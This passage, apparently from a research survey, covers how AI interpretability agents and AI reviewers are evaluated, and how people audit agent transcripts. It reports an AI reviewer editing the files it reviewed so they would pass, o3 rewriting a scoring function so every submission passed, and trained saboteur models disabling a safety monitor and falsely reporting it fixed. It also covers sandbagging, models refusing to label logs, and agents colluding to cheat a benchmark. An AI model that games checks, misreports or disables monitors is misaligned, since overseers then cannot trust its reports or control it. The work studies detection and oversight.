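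A ceiling would explain why the agent didn't beat the one-shot tool, but not why the experts scored more than 20 points below the agent on detection. The judge is a more likely cause of that gap. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while the automatic label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A passage containing "so far" fits both labels, so a competent judge should have done nearly as well with the expert's version, unless the passages that didn't activate the feature often contained the other phrases. All three methods were within two points of each other on the text-similarity score, which doesn't depend on a judge's yes-or-no decisions.

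The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that also wrote the automatic labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in the experts' labels confused it. A feature's strongest activations often look tidy, but they make up less than 2% of the total, and the rest are much noisier. A label that covers the noisy cases is more accurate but harder to apply. A stronger judge might be able to apply such labels, which would be easy to test. The claim that the expert labels were better also rests partly on the researchers' own criteria, which the experts wrote their labels to meet.

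The score also changed how the agent worked. On one feature it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording its answer to gain 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used its steering tool, because steering evidence doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. That matters for the roughly 15% of features that Parkhamchuk and Payne think are better described by their effect on the model's next word. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the one-shot tool's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring answer beat both the one-shot tool and the agent.

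### High scores without an explanation

A high prediction score may reveal little about the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In 1,001 scoring runs on GPT-2 small, the software that prepared the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marked tokens without using the label or the text.

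| Method | Balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 |
| Counting marks, without knowing how many the inactive passages carry | 0.905 |
| Counting marks, knowing that number | 0.969 |

The version without the extra information also scored higher on 500 new features, 0.902 to 0.844. Its advantage on a small set of Gemma features was too uncertain to show which version was better.

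The judges were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of one judge, a Llama model, barely changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. But a program that ignores the label can score above 0.84 on the original test, so a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weaker support for a label than it sounds.

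Chen's remedy is to accept a score as evidence for a label only if the judge beats the best rule that ignores labels when given the real label, but not when given a label shuffled in from elsewhere. On cleaner test passages, one scoring model was clearly using the labels, since its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the real labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones.

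A label can pass this check without describing anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar fuzzing scores for features from trained models and from models with randomised weights. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a label such as "the word 'stop'" might be true of one of its features and predict that feature's activity well, without describing anything the network does with the word.

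### SAEScientist-Bench

Prediction tests start with a feature and require a description. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses this by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, cats or tax filing. The agent has to find the feature that best represents the concept among 131,072 candidates in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. It writes test passages, sees which features respond, compares candidates and submits one. Each of the 20 tasks has an "expert" feature for comparison.

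Three scores measure the submitted feature f:

- Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp), where r_f and r_exp are the average positions of the submitted and expert features when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to the concept. Matching the expert feature gives 100.
- Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1). AUROC is the chance that the feature responds more strongly to a random passage about the concept than to a random control passage.
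- Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4). T_f is a judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how much of the concept appears in the model's output when the feature is switched on. T_base is the rating without steering, and T_random is the rating after steering in a random direction.

Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each task. The table shows six of them.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
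|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right passages. Some of their tests were clever. For example, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for "cat" that responded strongly to a sentence about a pet (32.9), but also to "Copycat killer" (44.0) and "Catalytic converter" (24.5). The agent concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it.

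Agents also misread results they already had. In one Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that responded more to the English passage (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms. The feature it chose responded at 70.25 to a medical history that contained no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 treated this as negligible in its report.

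The benchmark's main finding is the gap in steering. During the search, the agents could measure activations but not try steering, so their low scores show that a feature chosen by its activations often steers poorly. The scores don't measure how well the agents would do with a steering tool.

The expert features are also not a fully neutral standard. Tan and colleagues used the same passages to choose most of the expert features and to score the submissions, which helps the expert features on Activation. A feature can also lose many points just for being different from the expert feature. On one Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature (88.8 against 85.0). But its average position was 643rd and the expert feature's was 13th, so its Rank score was 100 × 26 / 656, or about 4. Its overall score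 was 64, against 95 for the expert feature.

On the property-listings task, a feature can get a high steering score even if it damages the output. Two features that agents submitted scored 90 and 94, while the expert feature scored 39. But switching on the agents' features left 32.5% and 52.5% of the outputs broken or severely repetitive. The judge recorded this damage separately, and it doesn't affect the score.

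### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require a human answer or a judge. It is based on the idea that if two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

A head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it passes on from them. Haklay and colleagues exchange the KQ weights of two heads, record how the model's next-word probabilities change, and then do the same with the OV weights. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

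dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P holds the original next-word probabilities, Q holds those after the swap, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

with each sum running over all possible next words. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. JSD_KQ is the divergence after the KQ swap and JSD_OV the divergence after the OV swap. Haklay and colleagues measure every pair of heads on 40 examples of the task.

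They use these distances to judge how well a set of clusters groups the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67, so it fits its cluster well. If the two distances were reversed, it would score −0.67 and probably belong in the other cluster. The score for the set of clusters is the average of the heads' scores.

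| Circuit | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

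Random groups score below zero because b uses the nearest other cluster, and with several clusters, one will often be closer than the assigned one by chance. A score near zero is therefore better than chance. The agent beat random grouping on every circuit but usually scored below the human experts. It again did about as well as the one-shot system.

The human groupings score only 0.02 on the coloured-objects circuit, so heads that share a label are barely more interchangeable than heads that don't. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, but on the Pythia circuit the two measures were almost unrelated.

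Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose between runs when nobody knows the answer. The agent's acronym groupings varied a lot, and the best of them scored 0.30, well above the human score of 0.16. Some of that gap is luck, since the best of many runs usually looks better than it is. Repeating the swaps on new examples would show how much of the gap is luck.

The test has several limitations. It covers attention heads but not MLPs. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable even if they do different things. A head may also fail in another head's place because it is suited to input from an earlier layer, so this failure doesn't prove that the two heads have different functions. Most importantly, the score doesn't use the written explanations. If the agent swapped the descriptions of two clusters, the silhouette score would stay the same.

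### A good score for an untested explanation

The agent's account of head 9.9 in the Mary-and-John task shows how these scores can miss the same error. The agent never distinguished its own rule (avoid the person acting) from the published one (avoid the repeated name). A judge would probably still match its description to the name movers, because no other group fits better. The swap test would miss the error too, because it compares the head with other heads and doesn't use the description.

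| What the score uses | What a good score supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A published analysis | The explanation resembles the human one | Human errors, memory and lucky guesses |
| A circuit built from a program | The explanation is right about that circuit | Whether the agent can explain a naturally trained model |
| Predicted activations | The label fits the texts that activate the feature | The feature's effect on the model's output |
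| Steering | The feature can push the output towards a concept | Whether the model normally uses it that way |
| Weight swaps | The grouped heads are interchangeable on this task | Whether the group's description is true |

None of these scores depends on how the agent reached its answer. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE, which must propose and test a hypothesis for each component, with Claude Code, a general coding agent that was free to choose its own method. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both identified the circuit's task in 77% of 31 cases. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of those cases. In 12 it only observed the model's activity, and in the other four it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

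Testing made some difference to the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's validation stage, the share of tasks the agent got right fell by 10 percentage points with Claude and 14 with Gemini, but by 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. The quality of the component descriptions fell by at most 0.07, so most of the good descriptions were already good before the agent tested them.

The testing still matters, because an agent that guesses well on simple circuits may fail on harder ones. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Some of the components look important under the logit lens but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the best task score on the artificial circuits. Gemini often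 mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but the result shows that a good benchmark score may be a poor predictor of how an agent will do on its next investigation.

SAEScientist-Bench has a similar example. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 finished within half a point of each other and chose the expert feature in 25 and 24 of 60 runs, respectively. Opus usually tested that feature directly before deciding. In 21 runs, Sonnet came across it but submitted something else without testing it. Someone has to read the record of their experiments to find this difference.

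## AI agents as reviewers of AI research

A person can usually tell from an agent's code and logs whether it tested an explanation or guessed it, but reading them takes hours. A reviewer agent, which is a language model with tools that checks another agent's research, can do much of this work faster. For example, it can rerun the code and compare the output with the report. But it also makes mistakes, and some may be the same ones the first agent made.

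### How MechEvalAgent works

Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) built MechEvalAgent, a reviewer agent for interpretability research that runs on Claude Code. Each project it reviews should include a plan, the code and data, a guide to the code and a final report. They argue that the plan should also record how the research agent revised its ideas. A finished paper usually leaves out the dead ends, but these show whether the agent changed its hypothesis when the evidence went against it.

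| Check | What MechEvalAgent does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with each other and with the original instructions | The report says a circuit works, but the recorded results show that it doesn't |
| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then has a new session of the same model repeat the study without seeing the report | The repeat gives a number more than 5% away from the reported one |
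| Generalisability | Tests the finding on another model and on new data | The finding holds only for the model the agent first studied |

MechEvalAgent hides the report from the model that repeats the work, which might otherwise copy the expected conclusion or work backwards from it. A separate evaluator then compares the old and new results.

Each check is a list of pass-or-fail items, with a short reason for each verdict. In the Mary-and-John study whose circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference, the code followed the plan, so MechEvalAgent passed the study on that item. It failed the study on the conclusion, the size of the effect, the justification and the statistics. A single overall grade would not have shown that the research agent did the planned work but misdescribed the result.

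The generalisability check is the least demanding. MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one successful example is enough to pass. Sometimes it only checked whether the early layers of another model did something similar, which human experts considered too little.

### How MechEvalAgent compares with human experts

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating published results and ten studying open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published human research. One human expert reviewed each project using the same checklists and instructions as MechEvalAgent, including the instruction to rerun the code.

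MechEvalAgent agreed with the expert on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. These figures are less impressive than they seem because MechEvalAgent passed about three-quarters of the items. If the experts passed items at the same rate, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them.

Agreement also depended on the item. It was 90–100% on most coherence items but only 30–40% on whether the code was redundant. MechEvalAgent flagged cases where an agent copied the same block of code several times, but the experts didn't mind the repetition.

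MechEvalAgent found 51 issues that the experts missed, and the experts found 20 that it missed. These counts come from comparing the two reviews of each project, so some of the 51 may be differences of interpretation, such as the dispute over redundant code. However, the experts mostly accepted MechEvalAgent's reasoning. Their average rating was above 4 out of 5 for every item, where 4 means "agree". The total of 51 is still uncertain because Bai and colleagues also give averages per project that would add up to about 137 issues found only by the agent. They presumably counted issues in two different ways.

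Some individual cases are more convincing than the total. MechEvalAgent caught the correlation measured on only 20 examples by rerunning the code, while the human expert had noticed nothing wrong. In another project, an expert criticised the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

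The experts were better at catching errors about what a number meant. For example, one of them caught the mislabelled support value from the translation task.

Running the code seems essential. Bai and colleagues also tested MechEvalAgent with only the final report, and with the full repository but no permission to run anything. Both versions failed too many items and often disagreed with the experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code. One wrote that an AI reviewer had found a bias that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". Another thought the AI reviewers were better than the human ones only at checking the code.

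MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human one. The experts averaged 1 hour for replications, 2.3 hours for open questions and 3.35 hours for human research.

MechEvalAgent has also shown a bias towards passing the work it reviews. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files under review to make them pass, although its prompt forbade this. It also played down negative evidence when its instructions were unclear. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated both problems, but the problems are worrying because they resemble the optimism that Goodfire found in its research agents, which a reviewer is supposed to correct.

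Repeating the review helps show which verdicts are unreliable. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project, and most items got the same verdict in all three runs in over 90% of cases. Taking the majority verdict raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%. It also raised the pass rate, because an item that fails in only one of the three runs still passes. When the possible error is serious, a single failure may be a good reason for a person to check the item.

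### Critics

A full review comes after the experiment, when the agent has already used its budget. Goodfire uses a critic agent to point out errors and weak methods in finished work, but it also has critics that intervene earlier.

One kind of critic agent watches the experiment as it runs and intervenes when the research agent tries to take a shortcut. This should work well against invented data, because the critic can stop the agent before the false data reach a chart or a later experiment. But a live critic has less evidence, because it can't know whether the agent would have found the problem itself a few steps later.

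Goodfire's researchers can also talk to an AI critic about an experiment in progress. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and spotted an error in the experiment's code. Researchers can ask about whatever looks suspicious, but this takes their time.

Goodfire supports these methods with examples and gives no detection rates. An example shows that a critic can catch an error, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the critic also needs to know how many errors it misses and how often it objects to good work.

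### Finding misbehaviour in agents' logs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They tested whether AI reviewers could recognise reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in other agents' logs. The logs came from general software and research tasks and didn't include interpretability research.

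The logs came from MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts built by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Contractors and METR staff checked 2,690 by hand, confirming 1,014 as harmless and 1,676 as showing some behaviour of interest. METR estimates that about 6% of the unchecked transcripts are mislabelled.

A reviewer scores each transcript on how suspicious it looks, and researchers choose the score above which a transcript is flagged. Hall and Thompson set the threshold so that the reviewer flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. At that threshold, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. METR's own tests a year earlier had caught 80–90% at the same false-positive rate.

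In one case that every reviewer caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving programming problems. It edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and it described what it was doing in its reasoning.

The dataset probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the dataset may lack cheating that these methods miss. METR found no natural cases of serious sandbagging. Almost all the sandbagging examples came from telling a model to underperform and then deleting references to that instruction from its reasoning. METR warns that many of these cases are obvious.

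METR's tests also found that access to the agent's reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking but was essential for detecting sandbagging. METR suspects this is because cheating has to appear in the code, whereas an agent that holds back may produce output that looks like an honest failure. The same is probably true of interpretability research. A reviewer can see from the code that an agent never ran an ablation, but the code may not show why the agent ignored a rival explanation.

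Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but the researchers kept METR's wording so that they could compare the results. The study therefore doesn't show how well these two models would label the logs.

Researchers conclude that AI reviewers are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching almost every case, because lowering the threshold for flagging it produces too many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at the lower threshold. That ratio depends on both how common misbehaviour is and how good the reviewer is.

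### How many flags are real

Suppose agents produce 10,000 findings and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong findings and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 0.8 × 100 = 80 wrong findings and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 correct ones, so only about one in seven of the 575 flagged findings is wrong.

The reviewer still saves a lot of work. A person who spent 2.2 hours on each finding would need about 1,265 hours to check the flagged ones, compared with 22,000 hours for all 10,000. The 9,425 unflagged findings would include 20 errors, or about 0.2%.

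Catching most of those 20 errors could require a lot of extra human work. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 15%, the reviewer would catch 15 more errors and raise 990 more false alarms. A person would have to dismiss 66 false alarms for each extra error caught.

The proportion of real flags changes dramatically with the error rate, even if the reviewer stays the same.

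| Findings that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% |

Current research agents may be closer to the bottom row. Fei and colleagues found an unsupported claim in 60.5% of runs, though one such claim doesn't make a whole finding wrong. At these rates, false alarms are a minor problem compared with the errors reviewers miss. As agents improve, a growing share of reviewers' flags will be false unless reviewers improve too.

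### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Two language models trained on similar data may well find the same errors difficult, which would limit how much a second reviewer helps. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% when their mistakes are independent, but more if they tend to miss the same ones.

Let p be the chance that each reviewer misses an error and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

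p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Both reviewers miss the same 12% of errors, three times the 4% expected if they were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is at the high end of what researchers have measured. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They used both the models' text answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's activations. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors that 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, made when checking labels for online shopping. The last column below applies the correlations from both papers to two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors.

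| Estimate | Correlation | Errors both reviewers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 4.0% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, text answers | 0.25 | 8.0% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes, different model families | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 12.5% |

None of these models was reviewing research, so the figure for reviewer agents could be higher or lower, but it would be unwise to assume that they are independent.

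Choosing a reviewer from a different company helps less than one might expect. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but accepted almost as many of the same false claims. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. About half of the shared errors came from the models' inaccuracy alone, which a change of family doesn't fix. By the formula above, two reviewers from the same family who each miss 15% of errors (with ρ = 0.36) would both miss 6.8%, compared with 8.2% for two reviewers from different families who each miss 20%.

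Reading a model's activations didn't make its errors more independent either. Gorbett and colleagues' probes shared fewer errors than the text answers did, but only because the probes were more accurate.

Large panels have the same weakness. *SynthAVE* estimates that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. With ρ = 0.36, 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 votes, and that the panel did at most barely better than its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did beat each of its members, so panels can be worth using, but a unanimous verdict from many models is much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

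Better models may still share each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This distorted grading, because a judge model that shared another model's mistake marked the wrong answer as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

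MechEvalAgent's reproducibility check is especially exposed to shared errors, because the same model repeats the study. If the model misinterprets a patching result, it may make the same mistake in the repeat, and the replication may count as successful. Bai and colleagues suggest trying a mix of models in future.

Tests with planted errors are more encouraging. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so some systems caught errors that the best one missed. But Litvak didn't measure false positives, and combining the systems' objections also combines their false alarms.

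The earlier example can show the trade-off. Suppose two reviewers examine the 10,000 findings, and the correlation between the two reviewers is 0.5 for misses and 0.5 for false alarms.

| Rule for flagging a finding | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 80 | 495 |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 88 | 730 |
| Both reviewers object | 72 | 260 |

Accepting an objection from either reviewer makes sense when a missed error would have serious consequences, as in a safety audit. Requiring both reviewers to object is better for a laboratory with few people to investigate objections.

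### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Tan, who helped to build MechEvalAgent, admits that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". An AI agent's review needs checking just as its research does, and a third agent brought in to check the review would need checking too. Agreement with human experts cannot settle whether a review is right, because experts also make mistakes. When MechEvalAgent correctly reports something that the expert missed, its agreement score still falls.

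Checking a finding is often easier than discovering it. An agent might try dozens of hypotheses before it finds a useful attention head, but a reviewer can remove that head and see whether the effect is real. If the reviewer provides code, a person can check its work by running a short test instead of repeating the whole review.

This works well for claims about what the code did and what numbers it produced, but less well when something is missing. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every system missed were ones Litvak had introduced by deleting information from the paper. To notice a missing control experiment, a reviewer has to think of it, which is part of what made the research hard. In the study of head 9.9, for example, a reviewer could confirm every attention score and still not realise that the agent should have tested a sentence with a third person as the giver.

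Reasoning errors are also hard for AI reviewers to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer, which used a small model, caught 27%. A stronger model might do better, but model size wasn't the only problem, since some reviewers noted the error in their working log and then left it out of the final review.

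The other answer is to test reviewers with planted errors of this kind. Someone adds known errors to research believed to be sound and counts how many the reviewer finds. No further reviewer is needed to check the first, because the person who planted the errors knows where they are. The test also gives a laboratory the detection rate it needs for calculations like those above.

A good test also includes unaltered work. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and ran their twelve reviewers on clean copies to measure false positives. Without the clean copies, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Rosu and Wang needed harmless targets in training for a similar reason.

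Such tests can show whether extra tools help a reviewer. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, looks up cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to verify numbers. It had an advantage in catching citation errors, except on the machine-learning papers, where it did about as well as the best single language model. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models already knew that literature better. Looking up cited papers may therefore help most in fields that a model knows less well.

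*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) applies the method to AI research records, corrupting some of the claims in an agent's record and testing whether an auditing agent can identify them. The auditor can read the files but not change them, which prevents the editing that Bai and colleagues caught MechEvalAgent doing. In a second experiment, machine-learning researchers get an hour to look for problems in an agent-written paper with 36 added errors. Some have the help of an auditing agent, while others have only the paper and code. This comparison is important because a reviewer agent could score well by itself and still be of little help to the person using it.

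Planted errors may not resemble real ones, which is their main weakness. Litvak doesn't know how the 100 errors compare with those in ordinary papers. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. With 71 of 100 errors caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, even for errors of the same kinds.

To test a reviewer of interpretability research, a laboratory could plant the mistakes that agents are known to make. It could replace a reported result with one from a different run, delete an ablation from the code but leave it in the report, or swap the descriptions of two attention heads. It should record a separate detection rate for each type of mistake, since a reviewer that catches every missing ablation may miss most of the swapped descriptions. These rates would apply only to a reviewer that is trying to find errors, because one that deliberately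 lets some through could pass the test and then let errors through in real reviews.

Some checks need no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must share an error. A laboratory could ask its reviewers in separate sessions whether a head is necessary for a task and whether the task works equally well without it. This method can't detect a reviewer that is consistently wrong, and the models in the study often were. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the researchers found that on three of the datasets the models' text answers were contradictory in only 30–78% of the cases where both models had accepted a false claim.

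## Can people review what the agents produce?

AI reviewers can do much of the reading, but someone still has to decide which of their objections are right and look for what they missed. Two investigations in 2026 show how people cope when agents produce more text than anyone can read. In one, a researcher picked out three sabotaging models within two hours. In the other, three people worked for six days and understood some of the most important events only at the end. Both teams mainly studied transcripts of what models wrote and did, not the models' internal computation, so they offer only indirect evidence about reviewing interpretability research.

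### An audit of five models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit of new models on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. To make the saboteurs, the researchers prompted a model to sabotage its tasks, removed the prompt and the private reasoning from the results, and trained on what was left. One saboteur was trained on attempts to do as much damage as possible, and the other two on sabotage meant to be hard to notice, though those two were sometimes openly destructive as well. The researchers didn't train any of the three to hide from an audit.

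Petri, the auditing agent, worked from about 700 instructions, each describing a situation to try, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. It summarised and scored each transcript, then wrote an overall report and calculated average scores for each model. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman got all five right, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, but the transcripts Bowman found are better evidence than the score. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It changed the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists, so they would never detect anything, and reported that the problem was fixed.

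Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage by the other two saboteurs, but the overall report left this out, and in the averages it was mixed with so many examples of ordinary erratic behaviour that it didn't stand out.

An example with invented numbers shows how an average can hide sabotage. Suppose a saboteur has 1,000 transcripts. Ten contain clear sabotage and score 10 out of 10, while the rest average 3. The overall average is (10 × 10 + 990 × 3) / 1,000 = 3.07, and a harmless model that behaves slightly worse overall could easily score 3.1. Sorting the transcripts by score puts the ten with sabotage at the top.

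Bowman recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was especially useful, although it wasn't designed to measure sabotage.

The comparison was harder than a normal audit because all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. One harmless model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman then looked for more clear sabotage and found none. Treutlein and colleagues think the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones. Petri's result of one in three therefore depends as much on the comparison models as on Petri.

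Two hours was enough partly because Bowman had to reach only five verdicts, and a few clear transcripts can settle a verdict about a model. It didn't matter that Bowman missed some of the evidence, such as the plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors that one saboteur wrote when given the words "The next time I'm deployed". But each research finding needs its own verdict, because a clear mistake about one attention head doesn't show whether the agent has described another correctly.

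The audit would also have been much harder if the sabotage had looked like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers haven't seen their auditing agents do effectively. A subtly wrong interpretation of a patching experiment looks more like an honest mistake than a disabled monitor does.

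### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to cheat on a benchmark and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI then gave outside investigators access to the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to work out what had happened.

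The three investigators were on site for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts' combined length to about 10,000 novels. At six hours per novel, one person would need 60,000 hours to read that much, or about 30 years of full-time work. In six eight-hour days, the three investigators together could have read the equivalent of 24 novels.

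Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. In each of twelve searches, the model looked through every transcript for one kind of behaviour and rated the examples from 1 to 5 for importance. An analysis agent then read the top-rated examples and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

This reduced the reading but didn't solve the problem, because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read or use much of what came from three of the twelve searches.

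The investigators also found errors in what they did read. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, and it expects that other errors remain.

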